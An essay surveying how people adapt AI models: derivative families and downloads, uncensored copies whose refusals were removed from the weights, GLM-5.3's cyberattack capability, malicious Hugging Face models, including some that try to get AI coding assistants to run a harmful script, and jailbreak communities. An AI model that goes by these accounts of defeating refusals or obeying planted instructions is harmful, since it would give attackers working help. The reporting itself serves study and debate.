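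Even a conscientious maker may struggle to work out which terms apply. One person built OrangeMix, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion for anime pictures, partly from other people's merges, and warns on the model card that many of the ingredients draw on a leaked model. Choksi and colleagues found users asking whether they could use OrangeMix commercially, because different websites gave different answers.

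Ford could threaten its dealers because each had a contract with the company, but a model's licence reaches models several steps removed from the original only if everyone in between passes it on, and these figures suggest that many people don't.

Large base models are usually labeled with many languages, while their descendants tend to be labeled with only one or a few, most often English. This runs against the hope that open models would mainly help speakers of neglected languages, but it does not refute it. Uploaders list the languages they think worth mentioning, and a model fine-tuned on English examples may still answer in Portuguese.

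The loss of documentation matters more, because most users would look in the model card for a model's intended behaviour. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives had a card with wording such as "automatically generated". Someone who finds a fourth-generation model may see nothing about what the original developer meant it to do or refuse.

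People leave things out of model cards partly from laziness and partly because they don't know what to write. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms and found that they were often unsure what to include. Some doubted that the norms of responsible AI, which developed around companies and their products, applied to open-source work. Others did not know how to measure properties such as bias in a model with no fixed task. Interviewees were also unsure whether the base model's developer, the fine-tuner or the person who finally puts the model to use should describe its risks. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each doubt is, but the last would be enough to explain why cards shrink down the generations, since everyone can reasonably assume that describing the risks is someone else's job.

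The clearest sign of reinterpretation is a change of task. In 23 per cent of pairs, the child was labelled for a different task from its parent. For example, a model that generates text might have a child that classifies it. In the other 77 per cent, the makers still regarded the model as the same general kind of thing, although "text generation" covers uses as different as tax advice and love letters.

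### Whose models people download

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the platform's complete download history, which outside researchers don't have. It covers 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Outdated software keeps downloading old models automatically when nobody needs them, so for most comparisons the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

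Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of model downloads. Stable Diffusion, released that year, did much to end their dominance. Individuals and online groups built large collections of artistic styles for it, many of them as adapters, and the share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty rose from a fifth to more than half.

Downloads then began to concentrate around Chinese companies. Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models for 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen model family together accounted for about 14 per cent.

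Those shares count each download towards whoever uploaded the file, which understates the influence of the companies that train base models. If a person downloads a volunteer group's compressed copy of a Qwen model, the download is counted for the group rather than for Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Counting this way also reveals the intermediaries that repackage other people's models. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads in that year, far more than DeepSeek. Together with comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for over 22 per cent. The mlx-community group converts models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips.

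Longpre and colleagues also asked trained annotators to record how people had made the most popular models. The figures below give each method's share of downloads in that group. A model can count under more than one method.

| How people made the model | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar low-cost fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
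| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Merges did much worse here than on the leaderboard. People seem to readily make them and enter them in rankings, but seldom download them. Quantized copies have become the most popular kind of derivative in the table, partly because models have grown. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads were therefore still of small models, and a minority of users with powerful machines pulled up the average.

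The intermediaries who repackage models resemble the firms that sold power kits to farmers. Both do a conversion properly once, so that thousands of people don't have to attempt it themselves. Farmers bought the kits to put their cars to a new use, but a repackaged model usually serves its original purpose on a different machine. The intermediaries have influence mainly through which models they choose to convert, because many home users can't run a model that nobody has repackaged.

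Some model developers now publish compressed copies themselves. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that trained the language model OLMo 2, published a 4-bit copy of it. In mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025), a programmer at the British civic-technology charity shows how to load that copy with a few lines of code. The programmer valued being able to run the model on one kind of infrastructure now and move it to another later.

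### What the counts leave out

All these figures depend on what people chose to publish and how they labelled it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts or patient records has little reason to upload the result, so the most commercially important derivatives may be the least visible. Longpre and colleagues also included only models that were still public when they collected their data, which leaves out any that Hugging Face or the makers had taken down, including any removed because they were harmful.

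Family trees contain only the parents that uploaders name. Ritch checked 101 of these claims against the models' weights. Two models appeared to be unrelated to their stated parents, and several others were much closer to a different model. One of these was labelled as a cut-down version of Qwen's base model but was an exact copy of a cut-down version of Qwen's instruction-following model. Ritch does not go as far as calling the labels wrong, and the sample was not random. A larger check, comparing a thousand models of 8 billion weights with one another, would cost about $30 in computing time, not counting the time to download them.

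In *distillation*, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The imitator may behave much like the original without containing any of its weights, so comparing weights cannot detect distillation. The imitator is not a derivative in the sense used here, but users may find it hard to notice the difference.

Besides Hugging Face, people share image models on Civitai, which opened in late 2022. By August 2023 it had tens of thousands of tuned models and an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Users liked it because they could see at a glance what kind of pictures each model made.

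Downloads are a poor measure of use. One popular program, vLLM, downloads a small, outdated Meta model every time its developers run their automated tests. Hobbyists may delete most of the models they download, while a company may serve a million customers from a single download. Text generators accounted for about a fifth of the downloads in the 2025 sample, so trends in the whole collection may not hold for chatbots.

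### Jobs the developers had not planned

Developers release general-purpose models expecting people to find uses for them, so no use is entirely unforeseen. But some uses are so specific that the developer probably didn't have them in mind.

*Can AI interview?* (2026) compared human interviewers with OpenHermes 2.5 in interviews for social research. OpenHermes 2.5 is a fine-tune of Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. Over text chat, it drew answers that were as relevant as those the human interviewers got, and not detectably less specific. The human interviewers were not experts, so the result doesn't show that the model could replace a skilled interviewer.

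The researchers used an open model for practical reasons. European data-protection law makes it awkward to send vulnerable people's words to a company's servers, and a small model can run on a university's own machines. They chose OpenHermes because its maker had published the fine-tuning data, although Mistral had not published the base model's training data. Mistral had trained the base model on general text, the maker of OpenHermes had fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and the researchers then applied it to their own task.

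Another group fine-tuned a language model for bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds. Crisostomi reports that this training weakened the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions, and that merging the model with its base restored much of that ability. The researchers could do this only because they still had a copy of the base model.

Crisostomi's experiments combined descendants of Mistral's models to solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Some of the descendants were good at mathematics and others at Japanese. A search program tried merging them in different proportions and selected among the results. The best merge scored 10 to 20 per cent higher than any model that went into it. Crisostomi's method cut the computation needed for the search fiftyfold, so it could run on a single graphics processor.

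All three projects extended what the model could do without changing its refusals. A developer would have little reason to object to any of them, and the people involved did not disagree with the developer about what the model was for. These people resemble the farmer who put a belt around his car's wheel, except that Mistral sent them no warning.

### Who makes derivatives, and why

There is little research on motives. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet systematically studied why people take part in developing open language models. The best evidence about hobbyists comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. Lee, Howison and colleagues read over a hundred of the forum's most-discussed threads from March 2023 to January 2025. The forum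 attracts enthusiasts, and its popular threads over-represent topics people enjoy arguing about, so the study is better evidence of which motives exist than of how common each one is.

Members repeatedly cited control as a reason to run models at home. One complained that a provider had updated a hosted model without notice and broken their work. Another resented sending private data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". A third wanted to use a language model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words on a local machine. Running an unaltered copy would address all three concerns.

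Members reached different conclusions about whether running models at home saves money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest provider. Another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Both could be right, since the first figure left out the price of the machine. Once people own the hardware, each further experiment costs almost nothing, and several members said this drew them into tinkering.

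Tinkering quickly became a group activity. When one member published WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tune made with a new training method, others asked for it in different sizes. The author could not afford to train them, so several members lent computing power, produced versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and released quantized copies of each. Some members also earned money by building custom models for businesses.

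Few users stay loyal to one model. Choksi and colleagues describe the communities on Hugging Face as nomadic because people gather around a new release, ask how to get it running, and leave when the next one appears. They found this pattern among people interested in finance, art and role-play, and among users of Apple's software. Developers who hope users will come to take their model for granted, as cyclists did the diamond frame, may find that users move on too soon.

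The tools for running models last longer than the models themselves. Forum members grew tired of updates that made their old model files unreadable, and adopted GGUF, a standard file format for running models at home. The copy of OLMo 2 that mySociety loaded was in this format. Hobbyists, charities and developers now largely agree on how to package and run a model, but they agree much less about what it should be allowed to say.

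Many hobbyists first run into that disagreement when writing fiction. Members of the forum used *uncensored* models for horror stories and erotic role-play because hosted models kept refusing to help. They called the safety filters "paternalistic" and compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some defended erotic role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Safety researchers commonly treat users' ability to remove a model's refusals as a danger of open weights, but Lee and colleagues found members who sought out open models for that ability. When asked about misuse, these members tended to answer that bad actors will exist whatever models are available.

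That answer leaves out people who never visit such forums, like the women in DeepNude's pictures. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that some of the adapters on Civitai reproduce a particular person's appearance. That person may not have agreed to this or even know about it.

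## Copies with the refusals taken out

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their refusals removed. That is between one and two per cent of the text generators on the site. The makers of these *uncensored* models remove the refusals by altering the weights. They disagree with the original developers about what a refusal is.

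Developers regard refusal as a safeguard that keeps a model from helping one person hurt another. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes refusals, calls it "censorship". Many hobbyists see it as a fault in a tool, like the Reddit users who compared a filtered model to a dull knife. These are rival meanings in Pinch and Bijker's sense, because each calls for a different design. If refusals are safeguards, developers should make them harder to remove. If they are faults, the model should refuse less often, and if they are censorship, it should not refuse at all.

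### Safeguard, censorship or fault

The makers argue that whoever asks a question is responsible for what they do with the answer. Removing the refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine", Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. Weidmann also holds that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to a Taiwanese summary of the article by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about these models but accepts part of the argument, because they help security professionals investigate weaknesses in software. Those professionals and criminals may ask for the same piece of code, so a model can't easily distinguish between them.

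"Censorship" is a harder word to defend. It normally means that an authority stops people from publishing or reading something, whereas a developer that trains its own model to decline a request leaves people free to look elsewhere. The word fits better when a model avoids a political subject to please a government. It also fits somewhat better if a few companies supply most of the models, because their refusals then limit what many people can readily find out. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models. That argument supports letting people change a model, but it does not make every refusal wrong.

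Critics worry more that the answers may harm people other than the user. Woodward calls the freely available copies "a natural magnet for the bad guys". According to 何, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks their benefits don't outweigh the risks and points out that nobody controls a model once it is released.

Woodward agrees with the hobbyists that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but sees offering finished copies to everyone as different. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much effort a finished copy saves. It saves less now that software automates most of the process than it did when removing refusals took expertise, but more people can also make their own copies.

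Some makers of uncensored models undermine the claim that they are only building models that answer questions. One uncensored version of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese model, is advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators say they have tested it generating working ransomware. Security firms also use "offensive" for attacks that clients pay them to attempt, so the label alone proves little, but it is odd to advertise ransomware to researchers. A model's purpose matters under Hugging Face's rules, which forbid models designed to break into systems. A model without refusals may or may not have been designed for that.

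In 2024, AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. The makers of uncensored models drew on this research. "I honestly feel a bit torn," Arditi told Stokel-Walker. According to 何, he wants a middle way between models that developers control completely and models that have lost nearly all their limits, and would like researchers to study how people could customise a model without removing every safeguard.

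Such a compromise would suit novelists, and probably many security workers, because they object to particular refusals, but it would not suit anyone who thinks a company shouldn't decide what a model refuses. It may also be difficult to achieve. If refusals of many kinds depend on the same small part of a model, as Arditi's discovery suggests, a crude change made to allow a horror story may also remove the refusal to write ransomware.

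### Counting the models

The fullest survey is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything published by 15 prolific makers. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates, and it classified 30 per cent as irrelevant. Among the rest, it identified 3,471 original uncensored models (published between January 2024 and early March 2026), 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

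Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The totals count entries on the site, so they may include the same weights more than once. But the survey leaves out private collections and other hosts, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. The figures are best treated as a rough estimate of the public part of the supply.

Production rose sharply in November 2025. Until then, removing refusals had required a working knowledge of how language models are built. Weidmann's program automated the job, and in its first month people used it to make 132 originals, more than half of that month's total. Makers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half.

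The program probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made by other or unknown methods, still well above 89. Some of those may also have come from the program, since a fifth of all originals carried no sign of how they were made. Hugging Face was also growing quickly. But automation did seem to keep people involved. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and about half of those who used the program published a second model, compared with a quarter to a third of those who removed refusals by fine-tuning.

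The makers mostly use whatever popular models are available. Chinese models were the source of 1 per cent of new uncensored entries in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and their share then stayed a little lower. The increase roughly follows the rise in downloads of Chinese models generally. 10a Labs found no sign that makers had come to prefer Chinese models for their own sake, and some of the most active makers still worked mainly with Western ones.

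Two earlier surveys found more models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covered 8,608 and also examined their behaviour. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj found that uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, and so failed to comply with about a quarter. Makers tend to advertise better results. One says its version of GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, and the company Venice.ai reports 2.2 per cent for a model it commissioned. Different test questions could explain some of the gap, but makers also have a reason to choose questions that make their models look good. Users who trust the "uncensored" label may get a model that still refuses a fair number of requests.

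In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models. They could not test hundreds of thousands of models one by one, so they looked at how the models were related. A model is probably uncensored if its maker trained it on data known to be harmful or started from an uncensored model. They mapped these links among 17,104 models, labelled 1,218 that they knew to be uncensored, and used a learning algorithm to infer the status of the rest. They then checked 84 of the models the algorithm had identified as uncensored, and all 84 were. If more than about 4 per cent of the identified models had been misclassified, a random sample of 84 would very probably have included at least one error. The check does not show how many uncensored models the algorithm missed.

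Their definition is much wider than the makers' own because it covers any model that lacks proper safeguards, including base models that never learned to refuse. The most popular model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, the unmodified base model behind the OpenHermes interviewer. Most people who downloaded it were probably building ordinary applications, so its download count is poor evidence of demand for models without refusals.

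The three totals measure different things and overlap, so adding them would count many models twice. In all three counts, a small number of people produced much of the supply. In Sokhansanj's survey, the top 5 per cent of producers made 60 per cent of the models. 10a Labs found that 22 makers, about 2 per cent of the total, had produced 31 per cent of the originals, while most makers had published just one.

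### Why copying matters more than production

When someone publishes an uncensored model, other people usually make quantized copies of it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged about two.

Each copy is in somebody else's account, often in a different file format. If the maker or Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies stay up until Hugging Face finds and removes them too. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms.

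The people who repackage models are mostly not the people who remove refusals. Only 24 per cent of those who removed refusals also repackaged models. Repackagers, who compress models, may have no opinion about refusals. The busiest account takes requests from the public, and its request page has attracted roughly 3,000 discussions. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only a small share of them uncensored. In sociological accounts of the bicycle's development, the groups that shape an artefact are those that see a problem in it. Repackagers strongly influence the outcome of the dispute over refusals even though they are largely indifferent to it.

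Repackaging is also concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the compressed copies and the largest alone making 36 per cent. The student describes himself as a member of the largest account's team, so the three are not fully separate. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, and suggests that a change affecting a few accounts would do more than removing originals one at a time.

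That may be true of future copies, but it would not recall the existing ones. Other people could also take over the work of compressing models, which is routine and much of it automated. Some of the accounts also do a lot of ordinary conversion, which would stop too.

The second-largest repackager in the survey, with 936 compressed copies, had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs wrote up its results. The researchers say that its models remain available in other people's copies, but they do not report how many. The claim that removal hardly reduces supply is therefore a reasonable inference from the pattern of copying, but nobody has measured the effect.

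Companies also use the network of volunteers who repackage hobbyists' models. Venice.ai, which sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model from a well-known maker, and volunteers then produced 73 repackaged versions of it. Much like the firms that sold tractor kits to farmers, Venice.ai makes money from something people were already doing, but it also gets free distribution.

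### What people build with them

10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that use or recommend these models and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. Another 92 programs were for erotic role-play or storytelling.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of the rise came before Weidmann's program appeared, so a surge in new models did not cause it. It coincided with the growth of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, with its own model library. About 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and 30 per cent depend on a single older family of uncensored models that is easy to install from it. Developers evidently had enough models already and needed an easier way to use them.

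10a Labs classified 25 per cent of the applications (411) as explicitly malicious and the other 75 per cent as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless applications. A program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it relies on an uncensored model, because the researchers treat the absence of refusals as a deliberate choice by whoever built the program. That is a fair assumption about someone who went looking for such a model, but less fair about someone who picked the first listed model that would run on a laptop.

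The malicious category is also broad, covering programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware as well as those offering content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". A person who regards refusals as censorship would say that this describes any novel a model had refused to help with. The 25 per cent figure therefore depends on a judgement about what refusals are for, and GPT-5's successors or a panel of hobbyists might draw the line elsewhere. The clearest cases are the nine programs 10a Labs found that were dedicated to generating malware.

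These numbers give little support to Weidmann's statement that most demand comes from legitimate research, since the largest category is general chat. But they don't refute it, because people doing research may use a model directly without publishing a program, and GitHub doesn't show how many people use the programs that are published. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of seven each, so most had probably attracted very little attention.

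### What GLM-5.3 changed

Refusals matter more as models become more capable. Of the entries 10a Labs counted, 41 per cent were small models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a good laptop. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, a far stronger model that anyone could download.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for the American developer Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In one test, each model had to write working code to exploit a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos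 Preview in 56 (14 per cent). The difference is small enough to be chance. In a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent, up from zero for its predecessor, and Mythos Preview scored 6 per cent.

One of Anthropic's researchers also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used the same model to build a similar page for Firefox.

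GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but they are weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Part of this difference may come from hosting rather than better training, since Anthropic uses automated systems to screen requests to its own models.

Stokel-Walker reports that a version of GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed complied with every harmful request in another of Anthropic's tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200, a trivial sum for a criminal business. But uncensored copies of GLM-5.3 may help attackers less than they seem to, because an attacker could often get the same help from the original. Removing the restrictions would make more difference in a model trained to refuse firmly. The findings on GLM-5.3 are thus mainly evidence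 of how capable open models have become, and of how little the original's restrictions did to prevent misuse.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since free models compete with the ones it sells. Wright (2026) argues in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race at home as with safety. Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. The chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more open American models, has bought Hugging Face. Epoch AI's experiment still supports Anthropic's measurements, and so does a 17 September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

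Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, but they also say the model can help defend computer systems. Mythos Preview could likewise be used for attack or defense, so Anthropic gave it to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Defenders get no such head start with an open model, because attackers can download it at the same time.

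### From supply to harm

The surveys show that uncensored models are common and easy to get, and the tests of GLM-5.3 show that some open models can do serious damage if misused. To show that uncensored copies have made the world more dangerous, researchers also need evidence of what people did with those copies and whether they could have done it without them.

The strongest evidence of harmful use concerns sexual material. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI services on the web and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. These offered things like erotic role-play, hacking help and malicious code, and some of the role-play sexualised children. One service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Producing harmful sexual material is itself misuse, so nobody needs to trace a later crime. But the 52 services also include ordinary adult role-play, which the study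 lists among criminal activities although many users would defend it.

Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build their own versions of the chatbots that criminals sell to one another. This shows that criminals want these models and think they are worth the effort, but not how many attacks followed or whether the attackers would have been less successful if they had used a hosted model and kept trying.

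The evidence on cyberattacks more generally has been changing quickly. In the early autumn of 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and there was "little public evidence that much has changed". The warnings of disaster were falsifiable predictions, and Lambert expected them to prove wrong. He thought that even a leak of Mythos Preview itself would have accelerated existing trouble rather than caused a sudden jump.

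A few weeks later, in what security experts called "Black October", researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Businesses and governments took sites offline for repairs, as Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*. The company in the headline sells AI without restrictions and had just cut its entry price. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it" and unsure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of repairs. He also stressed that finding a flaw is one step among several. For example, someone who has built a web page that attacks Firefox still has to get people to visit it.

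Black October is weak evidence about the effect of uncensored copies. A disclosure means that somebody, often a defender, found a flaw and reported it, and AI made both attackers and defenders faster. An attacker with AI might also be using an unaltered open model, or a hosted one through a stolen account. To blame the removal of refusals, investigators would need cases in which attackers used an uncensored copy and the original model would have refused to help, but the original GLM-5.3 often would have helped them.

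Uncensored models can also harm the people who download them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried malicious code, all advertised as uncensored. Two contained a program that lets an intruder control a Windows computer remotely, and the other three tried to make AI coding assistants download and run a harmful script.

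Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but far fewer computers may have been infected. The two models with the hidden program accounted for 1,946 of those downloads, and their uploader did not add the instruction that starts it until 26 November, a day before Malspark published. Anyone who had downloaded them earlier had the program but nothing to start it. Hugging Face disabled all five models. On 28 November, when Faisal (2026) covered the case in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, one copy was still available from Ollama.

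## Jailbreaking and companionship on hosted models

Nobody outside OpenAI can edit ChatGPT's weights to remove its refusals, because the weights stay on the company's servers. People who use a hosted model can only write prompts and adjust the settings the provider offers. They have still used these models in ways the developers did not plan. Some treat a model's rules as a puzzle and try to get around them with prompts. Others use a general assistant as a friend, a character in a story or a spouse.

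### Arguing with a refusal

Many ordinary users have tried jailbreaking. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36 per cent used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 906 completed a longer questionnaire and passed its quality checks.

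Many people who try to get around a chatbot's refusal would never call it jailbreaking, so Grosse and Ebert asked about it in steps. They asked 906 weekly users whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether they had tried to get the answer anyway. Of the 351 who had been refused, 231 had tried, which is roughly two thirds of that group and about a quarter of the 906. If the 906 were typical of weekly users, about 9 per cent of all UK adults had tried it by the summer of 2024, not counting any who had tried but used chatbots less than weekly.

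People who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot did so for entertainment (121 people), to find out what it could do (129) or to get particular information (120), and some gave more than one reason. Two wrote in their own reasons. One wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing, and the other thought the chatbot had misread the request and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong". Women made up 42 per cent of the sample but only 26 per cent of those who had tried. People who thought they knew a lot about chatbots were also more likely to try, but when Grosse and Ebert considered all the characteristics together, none reliably predicted who would.

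This broad definition of jailbreaking includes failed attempts and presumably also requests that were only repeated more politely. Grosse and Ebert doubt that the word fits most of these cases and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead. Their figures are therefore a good guide to how often people dispute a model's refusals, but not to how often they get past its safeguards. The novelist and the person whose request was misread both thought the model was malfunctioning, though its developer may have thought it was working correctly.

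### A hobby with its own manners

A much smaller number of people made jailbreaking a hobby. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people who posted most about jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others, much as Bijker did to find relevant social groups. Most of the participants were men, partly because only four of the twelve people they approached who were not men agreed to talk. Several participants worked in research or software at companies such as Microsoft and Google, and one handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

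The participants had no agreed name for the activity. Only two called it jailbreaking, while others called it prompt engineering, hacking, gaming, alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on "red teaming", a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses on one's own side. One participant defined it as getting a model to do something the user wants and "its creators did not want".

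By that definition, the hobby depends on having a developer's intended behaviour to work against. The enthusiasts, who most often compared the model to a fortress, need restrictions to overcome, whereas the makers of uncensored models want the refusals gone.

According to the published version of *Summon a demon and bind it*, most of the jailbreakers studied did it for pleasure and in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another couldn't get a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the comic-book character Drax, so asked for a scene in which they discussed their feelings, and enjoyed that more. Others had more serious motives, including one who wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Some already tested models for a living, and another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

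The hobbyists shared what they found and were careful to give credit. One participant, who had published a collection of examples, insisted that most of them were other people's work. Another estimated that the scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who passed ideas around in group chats and altered them as actors do in improvised comedy. Developers also read these public collections, because they urgently needed people who could find gaps in their safeguards, and so the hobbyists' rule-breaking helped companies enforce their rules.

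Participants worried about harm, but several disagreed with the developers about what counted as harmful. If a chatbot produces something rude that only the person who asked for it sees, one said, "who cares, right?" The same participant was much more concerned about a website that made illustrated children's stories, which somebody had manipulated into displaying beheadings. Others worried about misinformation and automated hacking. One thought that preventing offensive replies mattered commercially, for example in customer service, but doubted that it mattered much beyond that.

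All this is self-reported, and Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to a crime. They also included openness and the absence of malice in their definition, so their study can't show how many jailbreakers meant harm.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts involved, 79 per cent had shared only one prompt, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models as companies released them. Makers of uncensored models show a similar pattern.

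Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. Some took much longer because people on Discord asked one another not to repost them where the developer might notice. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed treated public attention as a reward, but the Discord users had reason to fear it, since a developer can block any prompt it knows about. Their secrecy could mean that they had harmful aims, or only that they wanted their prompts to keep working.

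The communities that shared jailbreak prompts were right to expect countermeasures. When Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71 per cent of them worked less than a tenth of the time. OpenAI had disabled most of the prompts the communities had shared over a year, although altered versions of the strongest one still worked.

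These results describe models that are now three years old. Defences have improved since, at least at some companies. In Anthropic's tests this year, simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Skill may therefore matter more now. Inie and colleagues cite an early experiment by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people from different backgrounds tried jailbreaking. Some succeeded without special training, though those who said they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better.

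### How an assistant becomes a partner

Jailbreakers generally know they are working against the developer, whereas many people who fell in love with ChatGPT began by using it as OpenAI intended.

The evidence comes mainly from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. The writer's partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7 per cent of them. It was Character.AI in only 2.6 per cent and Replika in 1.6 per cent, though both apps are built for companionship. Both have their own forums, which probably explains part of the gap.

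About one post in six described how the relationship had started. Around 60 per cent of these said it was unplanned, and most of those relationships had grown out of work or other practical tasks. One member described meeting their companion through creative projects and problem-solving. Members may tell such stories partly because an accidental romance sounds less desperate than a deliberate search for one, and people who introduce themselves on the forum often stress that they are not lonely.

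Community members make a companion by talking to the model and using the provider's own settings. One member advised correcting the model whenever its tone drifts and praising it when it gets the tone right: "Do it consistently, and it becomes yours." Others ask the model to describe their companion's style, then save the description and paste it into ChatGPT's custom instructions. They are using the same model weights that other people use for spreadsheets. Some members also wear wedding rings, or order mugs and pillowcases with their partner's portrait.

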